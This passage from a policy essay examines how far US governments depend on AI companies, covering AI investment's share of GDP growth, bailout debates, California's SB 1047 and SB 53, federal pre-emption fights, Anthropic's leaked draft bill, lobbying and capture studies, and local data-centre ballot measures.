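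Those categories include payroll software and drug research, and they were growing long before the AI boom. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a briefing from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, calculates that much the same categories added about 0.4 points a year on average between 2007 and 2019. Only the amount above that can plausibly be due to AI.

Imports require another correction, because GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP stays the same. The Economic Policy Institute suggests that a third or more of the equipment may come from abroad. Furman assumes that 75% of data-centre spending goes on imports.

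Applying these corrections to Sacks's quarter gives the following results.

| What is counted | Points of growth | Share of the 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All spending in the three categories | 1.52 | 76% |
| Spending above the usual 0.4 points | 1.12 | 56% |
| The same, if a third is imported | 0.75 | 37% |
| The same, if three-quarters is imported | 0.28 | 14% |

The last row is probably too low, since Furman's 75% applies to data centres and Americans write much of their own software. But even the share in the third row is half of Sacks's. The share also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. The same 1.52 points would have been only 35% of growth in the third quarter.

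The table leaves out share prices. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that shareholders spend about two cents more for each extra dollar of wealth. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks this spending explains why consumption was growing at 3.8% although total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6% in a year. When Furman adds the stock market to his simulation, the effect on GDP doubles to about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been.

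If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, Furman's model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. He describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but warns that it comes from just one model. Other activity would also replace some of what was lost. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year, and Baker cites reports of businesses that could not find construction workers. If data-centre building stopped, some of its workers could go back to building warehouses.

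An economy can depend heavily on AI investment even when that investment adds little to growth. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that forecasters expect investment by the big cloud companies to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to roughly 3% in 2027, and to stay there until 2029. Spending that stays at 3% adds almost nothing further to growth, but the economy would lose more if that spending collapsed. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs already thought in October 2026 that the boost was nearing its peak. A government that relied on growth figures might then conclude that it needed the companies less, even though a collapse would do the most damage at that point.

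### What officials believe

If officials overestimate the loss, they may defer to AI companies more than the economy requires. In November 2025, while still in office, Sacks cited a newspaper's estimate that AI investment accounted for nearly half of American growth in the first half of the year. He warned that a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards", as Asianet Newsable reported. In May 2026 he wrote that AI might be unpopular in polls but economic growth was not, and that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

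These statements closely follow Lindblom's reasoning about voters and investment. But Sacks had left office by May, and he had always favoured light regulation, so economic growth may have been his argument for a policy he wanted anyway. Slightly better evidence comes from a meeting he held with technology leaders and lawmakers near the end of his time in office, where, Bove reports, he criticised attempts to slow AI because they would damage growth. Showing deference, however, would require an example of a rule that the administration wanted but dropped for fear of losing investment.

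Sacks also compared the present with a world in which AI stops altogether, which hardly any proposed rule would bring about. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. If a safety-testing requirement cost developers $50 million a year, the direct cost would be less than a hundredth of 1% of that spending. The rule could still reduce investment if it delayed valuable products or made investors expect stricter rules later. But anyone who opposes it on economic grounds has to estimate those effects, and the size of the whole industry is little help in doing so.

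The Economic Policy Institute is more cautious than Sacks, and in its briefing it doubts that AI spending alone was keeping the country out of recession. It estimates that AI investment was adding about 0.35 percentage points to growth beyond the usual amount, and that if share prices returned to more normal levels, consumption would fall by about 0.65% of GDP. Together the two effects come to roughly one point. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, the slides for the briefing, Bivens calls a shock of that size "halfway to recession". In a later post, *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, the institute puts the combined contribution at over a point and regards both parts as fragile.

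It advises meeting any slump with lower interest rates and federal aid to struggling families. This is close to Kalecki's solution of public spending, and it looks more feasible for the United States in 2026 than it was for France in 1981, because foreigners readily hold dollars. Consumer prices had also risen 3.8% over the year to October, so the Federal Reserve had reason to want somewhat less spending, whether on AI or anything else. But lower interest rates would not repair a particular AI company's finances.

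### The "federal backstop"

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a "federal backstop", a government guarantee that would make the company's chips easier to finance. Many people took this as a request for a future bailout. Sacks ruled one out, saying the country had several frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected the idea, writing "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*.

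Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from appearing too big to fail even if no bailout comes. This impression reassures lenders and foreign governments that are considering deals with the company. It also gives politicians a reason to keep supporting AI, since they don't want to preside over a stock market crash. Friar's remark damaged this strategy because it forced the White House to commit itself publicly.

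Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Governments rescue companies that employ many voters in important places, as the carmakers did in Michigan, or that supply something strategically vital, as Lockheed did in 1971. OpenAI has few employees, most of them in California, which is not a swing state. Other companies could take over its staff and computing capacity. A rescue would be unpopular because AI is unpopular. The strategic argument would also be weaker by the time a company needed rescue, because the company would have just missed the revenue that was supposed to prove AI's importance.

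Others expect OpenAI's failure to spread. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios that cloud companies buy chips partly for fear of falling behind, and that this fear would vanish if OpenAI stumbled. Perhaps half of the investment that was raising growth could then stop. Chips also back billions of dollars in loans, so a fall in their price would hurt lenders. Singh still thought the government would let OpenAI fail.

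Promises made before a crisis are weak evidence of what a government will do in one. In September 2008 the American government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, then rescued AIG the next day. When Sacks's November warning about recession revived questions about a bailout, he said he was puzzled that anyone could read it that way. But his position leaves room for a reversal like the one in 2008. He wanted the government to let one company fail while keeping the industry growing, which is possible only if one company's failure does not bring down the others.

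Like Lindblom's automatic punishment, the fear of such a collapse gives a company power without anyone having to make a threat. But the company has this power because it is fragile, while Lindblom's managers have theirs because they can choose whether to invest.

### Developers and their suppliers

The companies that train frontier models make only part of the investment in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), separates the AI labs from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which build data centres and lease computing capacity to the labs. Google is both an AI lab and a cloud provider. Chip companies such as Nvidia sell to all of them.

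Long contracts connect these companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Axios puts OpenAI's spending promises at more than $1 trillion. These sums cover many years, so they aren't comparable to a single year of GDP.

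The commitments make Anthropic important to its suppliers, but a company that has promised to pay for computing cannot easily punish a government by buying less. Anthropic also needs governments to approve the power lines and data centres that its suppliers are building. Cloud providers are in a stronger position, because they have other customers and can decide each year how much to build. If investment gives business a privileged position, that position belongs mostly to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have it mainly through the demand they create.

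A limit on how developers may train or release models would affect the labs first, while a limit on water or electricity use would first affect whoever owns the data centre. If a lab warned that limits on training or release would reduce investment, it would be talking about money that other companies control.

### Government as a customer

Governments also depend on AI companies for tools they use themselves. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots at $1 for the first year. A company may charge so little because it expects agencies to find the product hard to give up.

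Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, describe a "privatization-dependency loop" in which an agency outsources a task it cannot perform well and comes to depend on the supplier. The supplier gains political leverage and uses it to win the next contract. They argue that large technology companies differ from the last century's oil companies, which influenced American policy but never ran the government's records, communications and analysis.

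The case that governments depend on these companies is strongest for cloud computing, where moving an agency's data and software to another provider can take years. It is weaker for AI models. An office that drafts letters with one company's chatbot could switch to another's within weeks, though approval for classified work takes longer, which protects companies that already have it. The Pentagon signed four contracts at once, apparently to avoid relying on one supplier, and it had other suppliers to turn to when it fell out with Anthropic in 2026.

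Buying from several companies does less to reduce a government's dependence on their expertise. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that officials rely on technology firms to understand the systems they are supposed to oversee, partly because firms can pay researchers far more than universities can. A government can reduce this dependence by hiring its own specialists, as Britain did when it set up an AI safety institute in 2023, but those specialists still need companies to give them access to unreleased models.

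### China as an exit threat

Tesla could have built its factory outside Brandenburg, but an American AI company that wants to avoid regulation rarely needs to threaten to leave, because it can warn that China will get ahead. Sacks used this argument against state laws in January 2026. If states passed 1,200 different AI laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026). An executive order of December 2025 had similarly linked global AI dominance to companies that were "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

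The argument that regulation would help a foreign rival works like an exit threat, since in both cases the government believes that a rule will hand something valuable to another country. Unlike an ordinary threat to move, it can work even if the company cannot move and makes no threat. Competition among American companies does not weaken it, since a rule that slows all of them still helps the rival. Because the loss would affect national security as well as jobs, officials who care little about business may take the argument seriously.

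Rivalry with China can also give a government reasons to restrict companies. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to Nvidia. An official who fears China may also want strict security at the labs so that nobody can steal their models. Rivalry therefore helps companies only when officials think a rule would slow American progress without protecting it.

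People who warn that regulation would lose the AI race often overlook the empirical question of how much a particular rule would slow progress. A reporting duty that takes three engineers a month would slow it far less than a ban on training large models. They also assume that a short lead is very valuable. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months anyway, a delay of a few weeks gives up much of the lead but perhaps little lasting advantage. Those who expect AI to speed up its own development would reply that even a brief lead could become permanent.

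### Competition and fixed assets

Governments may depend less on any one frontier AI company if they can choose among several. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) replies to legal scholars who fear that one or a few firms will control AI. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Frontier AI seems to fit this definition because training a model is very expensive, while answering one more question is cheap.

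Goldstein and Salib answer that a developer that can wait about six months can build a nearly equal model for far less money. One reason is that capability rises slowly as computing power increases, so a slightly less capable model is much cheaper to train. Another is that training methods keep improving. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that models become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $580 million in six months and $330 million in a year. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matter less than they used to, because developers now improve models by training them on problems with checkable answers, so having many users doesn't give a company an unbeatable lead.

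Competition among developers is a good reason to think that a government can do without any one of them. If OpenAI refused to accept a rule, its competitors would gladly take its customers, and they also compete for contracts, permits and the president's goodwill. But Lindblom's argument doesn't require a monopoly, because many small investors can punish a government together. Goldstein and Salib also leave out chips and cloud computing, where most of the industry's investment takes place. Many of the companies that follow the leading developers with cheap substitutes are Chinese, so they do little to reassure a government whose main worry is China.

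A cloud provider can make states compete for a data centre before it builds, but once the centre is built, the company has spent the money and cannot move the building. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, when he observed that governments often demanded better terms from foreign mining companies once the mine was open. The local government also has fewer jobs to protect by then. Bove cites Brookings researchers who found that a large data centre's local benefits fall substantially after construction.

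The companies keep some leverage even after a data centre is built, because its chips wear out or become outdated within several years. An owner who dislikes new taxes can install the next generation of chips elsewhere. Moving the machines may not avoid regulation, however. If a law applies to every model sold in a country, a developer has to comply or give up that market, wherever it trains the model.

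### A future tax base

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) forecast that governments will come to depend on AI companies much more than they do now. Both start from the fact that modern states rely largely on taxes paid by workers. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and only about a tenth from corporate income tax. It therefore has a financial reason to want a healthy, educated and employed population.

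If AI did most of the work, wages and the taxes on them would shrink. Governments would need revenue from AI companies instead, and would lose one of their reasons to look after everyone else. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that states have also needed people as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI could take over those jobs too.

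If a few companies paid half of all taxes, the government would depend on business more directly than Lindblom imagined. In his account, officials fear losing investment because voters would lose their jobs. In this case, they would fear losing tax revenue, and each company would be large enough to threaten them deliberately.

The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong institutions it already had. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Like Norway, most countries facing automation would start with elections and established tax offices.

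Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario that would undermine the forecast in another way. In it, competition keeps AI companies' margins very thin and customers receive most of the benefit. The companies would then pay little tax, and governments would have to tax consumption or the profits of businesses that use AI. Governments could still fund schools and hospitals without depending on a handful of developers.

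There is little sign of the shift so far. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market have been small and mixed. The Economic Policy Institute notes that profits' share of income in non-financial companies fell after the end of 2023, while businesses were adopting AI. It adds that even an optimistic forecast, in which AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, would only repeat the acceleration of the late 1990s, when workers did well. This is a fair answer to predictions about the next few years, but it does not refute Kulveit or Drago, who write about AI that could replace nearly all workers, which no earlier technology did.

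### Evidence that would settle the question

Official statistics could settle much of the argument about growth. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, covers the public data already available. A separate account for AI would help more if it recorded spending on data centres, chips and models net of imports, and distinguished developers from cloud providers. It would end disputes like the one over Sacks's 75%, though economists would still have to estimate what workers and capital would otherwise have been doing.

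To learn how investment responds to a rule, researchers need lists of planned projects from before and after it, including those later cancelled. Even a perfect figure for AI's share of GDP would not show that response. Researchers could compare places or companies that the rule covered with similar ones that it did not. If cancellations rose only where the rule applied, the threat to investment was real. Officials had less to fear than they thought if companies warned of cancellations and then built anyway.

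Assessing strategic dependence requires different evidence. An agency could test how long it would take to replace its main AI supplier, how much that would cost and how much quality would suffer, much as banks rehearse computer failures. Treasuries could publish the shares of revenue that come from AI companies and from wages in the occupations most exposed to automation. If the first share rose for several years while the second fell, the tax-base forecast would deserve much more weight than it does now.

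## Who wins when AI rules are made?

A government can depend on AI companies and still regulate them, so who wins fights over AI rules has to be tested separately. If structural power decides these fights, we would expect officials to make concessions before any company lobbies, to justify them by citing growth or jobs, and to concede most where the industry is largest. If instrumental power decides them, we would expect changes to a bill to match what particular companies asked for, and the side with more money or better access to usually win. Pluralists would expect mixed results, with companies often on opposite sides and losing when enough voters or rival groups object.

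The reasons officials give are weak evidence of whether lobbyists influenced them, because lobbyists also talk about jobs. A governor who warns of lost investment may have believed it all along or may have heard it from a lobbyist the week before. Timing and the exact words that lawmakers add to a bill or strike out are more informative.

### California's two safety bills

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire outside auditors and take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

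Lobbying began long before the veto. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected, while Anthropic sent Wiener a list of changes it wanted. According to CoinGeek, Anthropic particularly disliked the provisions that let the state sue a company before any harm had occurred and that created a Frontier Model Division to police advanced models. In August Wiener dropped the division and limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

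Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists 19 changes that Wiener made in August. Calvin worked for a group that supported the bill, and he presents the amendments as sensible compromises. Some made the bill stricter. For example, developers would have had to publish safety plans that the earlier text let them send privately to the division.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
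|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board | No new regulator |
| Outside audits | Required | Required | Not required |
| Safety plans | Sent to the division | Published, with the full text open to the attorney general | Published, with trade secrets removed |
| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million |

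The August amendments closely matched Anthropic's requests, as theories of instrumental power predict. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the other companies still wanted a veto, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that SB 1047 might curtail innovation. An official who feared losing the industry would say much the same. But his main complaint was that the bill singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Yet he signed SB 53, which also singles out the biggest developers, only five of them by the San Francisco Public Press's count. He did not strictly contradict himself, because a law that mainly requires disclosure can be less precise about whom it covers. Still, the complaint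 about size probably doesn't explain the veto. The parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks, above all the audits, are a better clue to what he objected to.

Some politicians did fear that companies would leave. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that Nancy Pelosi was among the critics who said the bill would "kill California tech". Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved little, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state. Withholding models would have meant giving up customers in the world's fourth-largest economy. The threat was therefore weaker than Lofgren suggested, but officials may have believed it. Both warnings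 came after months of lobbying, so neither shows officials giving way unprompted.

Wiener complained in a statement issued through the California State Senate that, according to Newsom's veto message, SB 1047 "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose something better and chose Fei-Fei Li to lead it. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's AI start-up had raised $230 million and that she had vocally opposed SB 1047. Despite Li's industry ties, her group's June 2025 report recommended that outsiders audit companies' safety practices. But the legislature deleted audits from SB 53 shortly before the final vote.

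In the same few weeks, legislators also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the requirement to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, unless someone was injured or killed. They made the bill stricter in one way, by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's staff, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. It added that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group. When asked who had requested which edit, the office said it was unable to answer. Few voters would notice a deleted clause about audits, so these were good conditions for quiet politics. But without names, nobody can tell whether a lobbyist demanded the deletion or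 an official offered it to avoid another veto.

California's final AI transparency bill passed by 57 votes to 7 in one chamber and 29 to 8 in the other, although the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic endorsed it and that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote in support. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or international rules instead. After he signed the bill, Meta called the law a positive step. The industry was divided and did not prevent California from adopting a safety law, but it got much of what it wanted in the law's requirements.

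*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) repeats the figure of 32 companies out of 50 and adds that the Bay Area attracted more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024. Newsom had cited the industry's importance a year earlier to help justify a veto. Because he used the same argument when vetoing one bill and signing another, the argument by itself can't show that structural power decided either outcome.

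New York allows a rough comparison with California. In 2024 it had 5.8% of American AI job advertisements, against California's 15.7%, so its officials had less to lose. Its legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. But when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she obtained amendments that cut the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. New York ended up with penalties similar to California's even though it depended less on the industry, so the size of the local industry does not explain the result well. Hochul may have wanted to match California, which would spare companies from following two sets of rules.

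### Pre-emption

Many AI companies would prefer one national law to fifty state laws, especially if the national law imposes few requirements. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies supported this provision, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

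The margin exaggerates the defeat, because Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to keep the provision, voted to remove it after an attempted compromise collapsed. Even so, wealthy companies with the support of senior administration officials lost a public fight in a Congress that their allies controlled. Pluralists can easily explain this, because the companies' opponents included governors from the president's own party.

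Republican leaders tried again that November to pre-empt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. In an executive order a few days later, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked mainly by making state legislators expect a lawsuit or a loss of funds.

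Trump's order fits two of the explanations equally well. It linked light regulation to American dominance in AI, as an official worried about investment would. But the companies had also been asking for pre-emption for most of the year, and David Sacks, who championed it inside the White House, came from the venture capital industry. The order therefore isn't clear evidence of structural power.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise AI bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI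 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In early December, the country still had a patchwork of state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.

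The companies' wish for a national law also suggests that threatening to leave a state doesn't give them much protection. Hacker and Pierson showed that before the Depression, manufacturers did well when the states made social policy, because a factory could move to a state with lower taxes. AI companies have instead been trying to take decisions away from the states. They also have reason to dislike following different rules in each state, but so did manufacturers in the 1920s.

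### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine the companies periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

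California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures, 50 casualties or $1 billion, to define the disasters that companies must plan for. Anthropic's draft uses its figures to limit what the government may do. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Whether it would depends on how far a court would let the government stretch its existing powers, which nobody has tested. The draft's audit rules require more of companies than SB 53 does, but the evaluators would need no licence, and a company that pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed.

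*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company on the defensive. Within four days of publication, Anthropic had called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone beyond what he intended, and that he had not read it himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

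If Amodei's account is right, Congress asked a company to help write the law that would govern it. This is instrumental power, but it would not show up in spending figures, because Anthropic supplied expertise that congressional offices lacked. The episode also fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. Anthropic had talked openly about its policy framework since June without provoking a comparable reaction, and it retreated when the detailed text became public. However, Congress had passed nothing based on the draft, so the episode shows that Anthropic had access to lawmakers but does not show that it got the law it wanted.

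### Spending and rival committees

AI companies' lobbying budgets were still small when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta reported about $24 million across all issues. These figures exclude state lobbying. Money alone does not seem to buy influence over a bill's text, since Anthropic spent the least of the three on federal lobbying and had the most visible effect on SB 1047.

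Election spending is larger, and the companies spend some of it against one another. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would oppose candidates who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". In August 2025 the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. The group supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

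The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. That result is a poor measure of the committees' success because Leading the Future had backed members of both parties. Counting winning candidates would not be much better, because a committee can improve its record by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Researchers would learn more from close primaries in which AI money was a large share of the total, and from whether candidates changed their positions after a committee entered the race. Election results also would not show whether a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign.

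The split between Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future weakens any claim that business has a single position on AI safety, but it does not mean that the two sides cancel each other out. All the large developers want to keep deciding for themselves what to build. They disagree mostly about how much testing and disclosure the law should require, which Lindblom would have called a secondary issue.

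### Studies of capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. It defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, and those in 13 named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners. Ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research. Only four considered donations and gifts important at the time.

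Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought the appearance of an industry consensus mattered most, because "governments are often very deferential to industry".

That remark sounds like Lindblom, but the study could not really test his theory. The interviewer showed each expert a list of mechanisms that did not include a government's dependence on investment. Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that investment in legislators' districts did not come up in the interviews. The experts described companies warning that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China or slow economic growth, and Wei and colleagues classify such warnings as agenda-setting. The warnings may work because officials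 already fear these outcomes, in which case lobbying reinforces structural power.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, also categorises the ways companies influence regulation. For ways to prevent capture, it draws on the experience of campaigners against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, who called for binding rules on how governments deal with companies. Such a catalogue helps people recognise influence, but it cannot show how often companies get what they want.

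Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied a more easily measured channel, the written comments that American federal agencies usually invite from the public when considering a rule. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as those from businesses. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have cited the most sources.

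Tran and colleagues find little sign that companies use public comments alone to capture regulators with information. But a comment with few citations may still be influential, and the study did not measure whether agencies changed their rules. A large developer can also meet officials privately, and may rely less on citations than a university does. The finding does weaken the argument for deferring to companies because they provide the best evidence, at least when they have to present it in public.

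### Voters and data centres

On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which would restrict construction, according to a CNBC count given in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

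Culpepper's theory predicts this result, since business should lose its advantage once voters care about an issue. A simple version of Lindblom's theory fits less well, because it predicts that voters will punish officials who lose investment, and here voters turned investment away themselves. Their choice makes some sense because a data centre employs few people once it is running, while its neighbours may pay more for electricity. Voters might have been much more willing to accept a car factory with 12,000 jobs.

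These towns are not representative of the country, because people organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong, and many other councils have approved data centres without a vote. A company that loses in one town can try the next, so the measures may have moved more investment than they prevented. The measures are good evidence that the industry can lose on a local issue that voters follow closely, but we can learn little from them about technical rules for training and testing models, which don't expose residents to smells or noise or affect their electricity bills.

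### Would a regulator serve the companies?

A strong national regulator is one possible response to industry influence. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues against this approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He uses public choice theory, which assumes that officials and lobbyists respond to incentives like everyone else. An agency that oversees a complicated technology has to rely on what companies tell it, and its staff may come to share the companies' outlook even without corruption.

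Ball is even more concerned about other industries. AI threatens the income of some of the most powerful interests in American politics, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. For example, they might persuade it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts.

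Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete, which Ball expects to make them faster and better informed than a government agency. But they would depend on developers for business, much as rating agencies depended on banks before the 2008 crisis. Banks paid the agencies to assess their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating, and the agencies gave top marks to many securities that later collapsed. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win business, but these need a public body competent enough to notice when a certifier has become too lenient. That body would face some of the same pressures as the regulator he wants to avoid.

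Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects dominant companies to shape any new AI law in their favour, and would rather let judges apply general laws on fraud and injury. SB 53 doesn't fit his prediction that such laws entrench incumbents, because its duties fall on the largest developers and not on their smaller rivals. Wei's experts likewise worried more about weak rules than about rules that exclude competitors, and Ball himself says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such protection. The danger of capture is real, but it applies to legislatures as well as agencies, since the audits disappeared from SB 53 even though no AI regulator had been set up.

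### Records and comparisons that would help

The governor's and legislators' files on SB 53 could settle more than further argument would, because they could show who requested each edit between July and September 2025. If companies asked for the audits to be removed and staff then removed them, lobbying is the most likely explanation. If the governor's staff asked first and cited lost investment in their memos, this would be the clearest sign yet of structural power over AI policy. If they instead wrote that audits were impractical, that would support neither explanation.

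A larger study could follow the method Baumgartner and colleagues used in Washington. Researchers would draw a random sample of AI proposals from many states, including those that never reached a vote, and record who wanted what, how much each side spent and how much the press covered each proposal. If states with more AI investment weakened their bills more, even where companies hardly lobbied, this would support Lindblom. If the weakening depended instead on spending and meetings, lobbying would be the better explanation. If the companies' success depended mostly on how many rivals they faced, this would support the pluralists.

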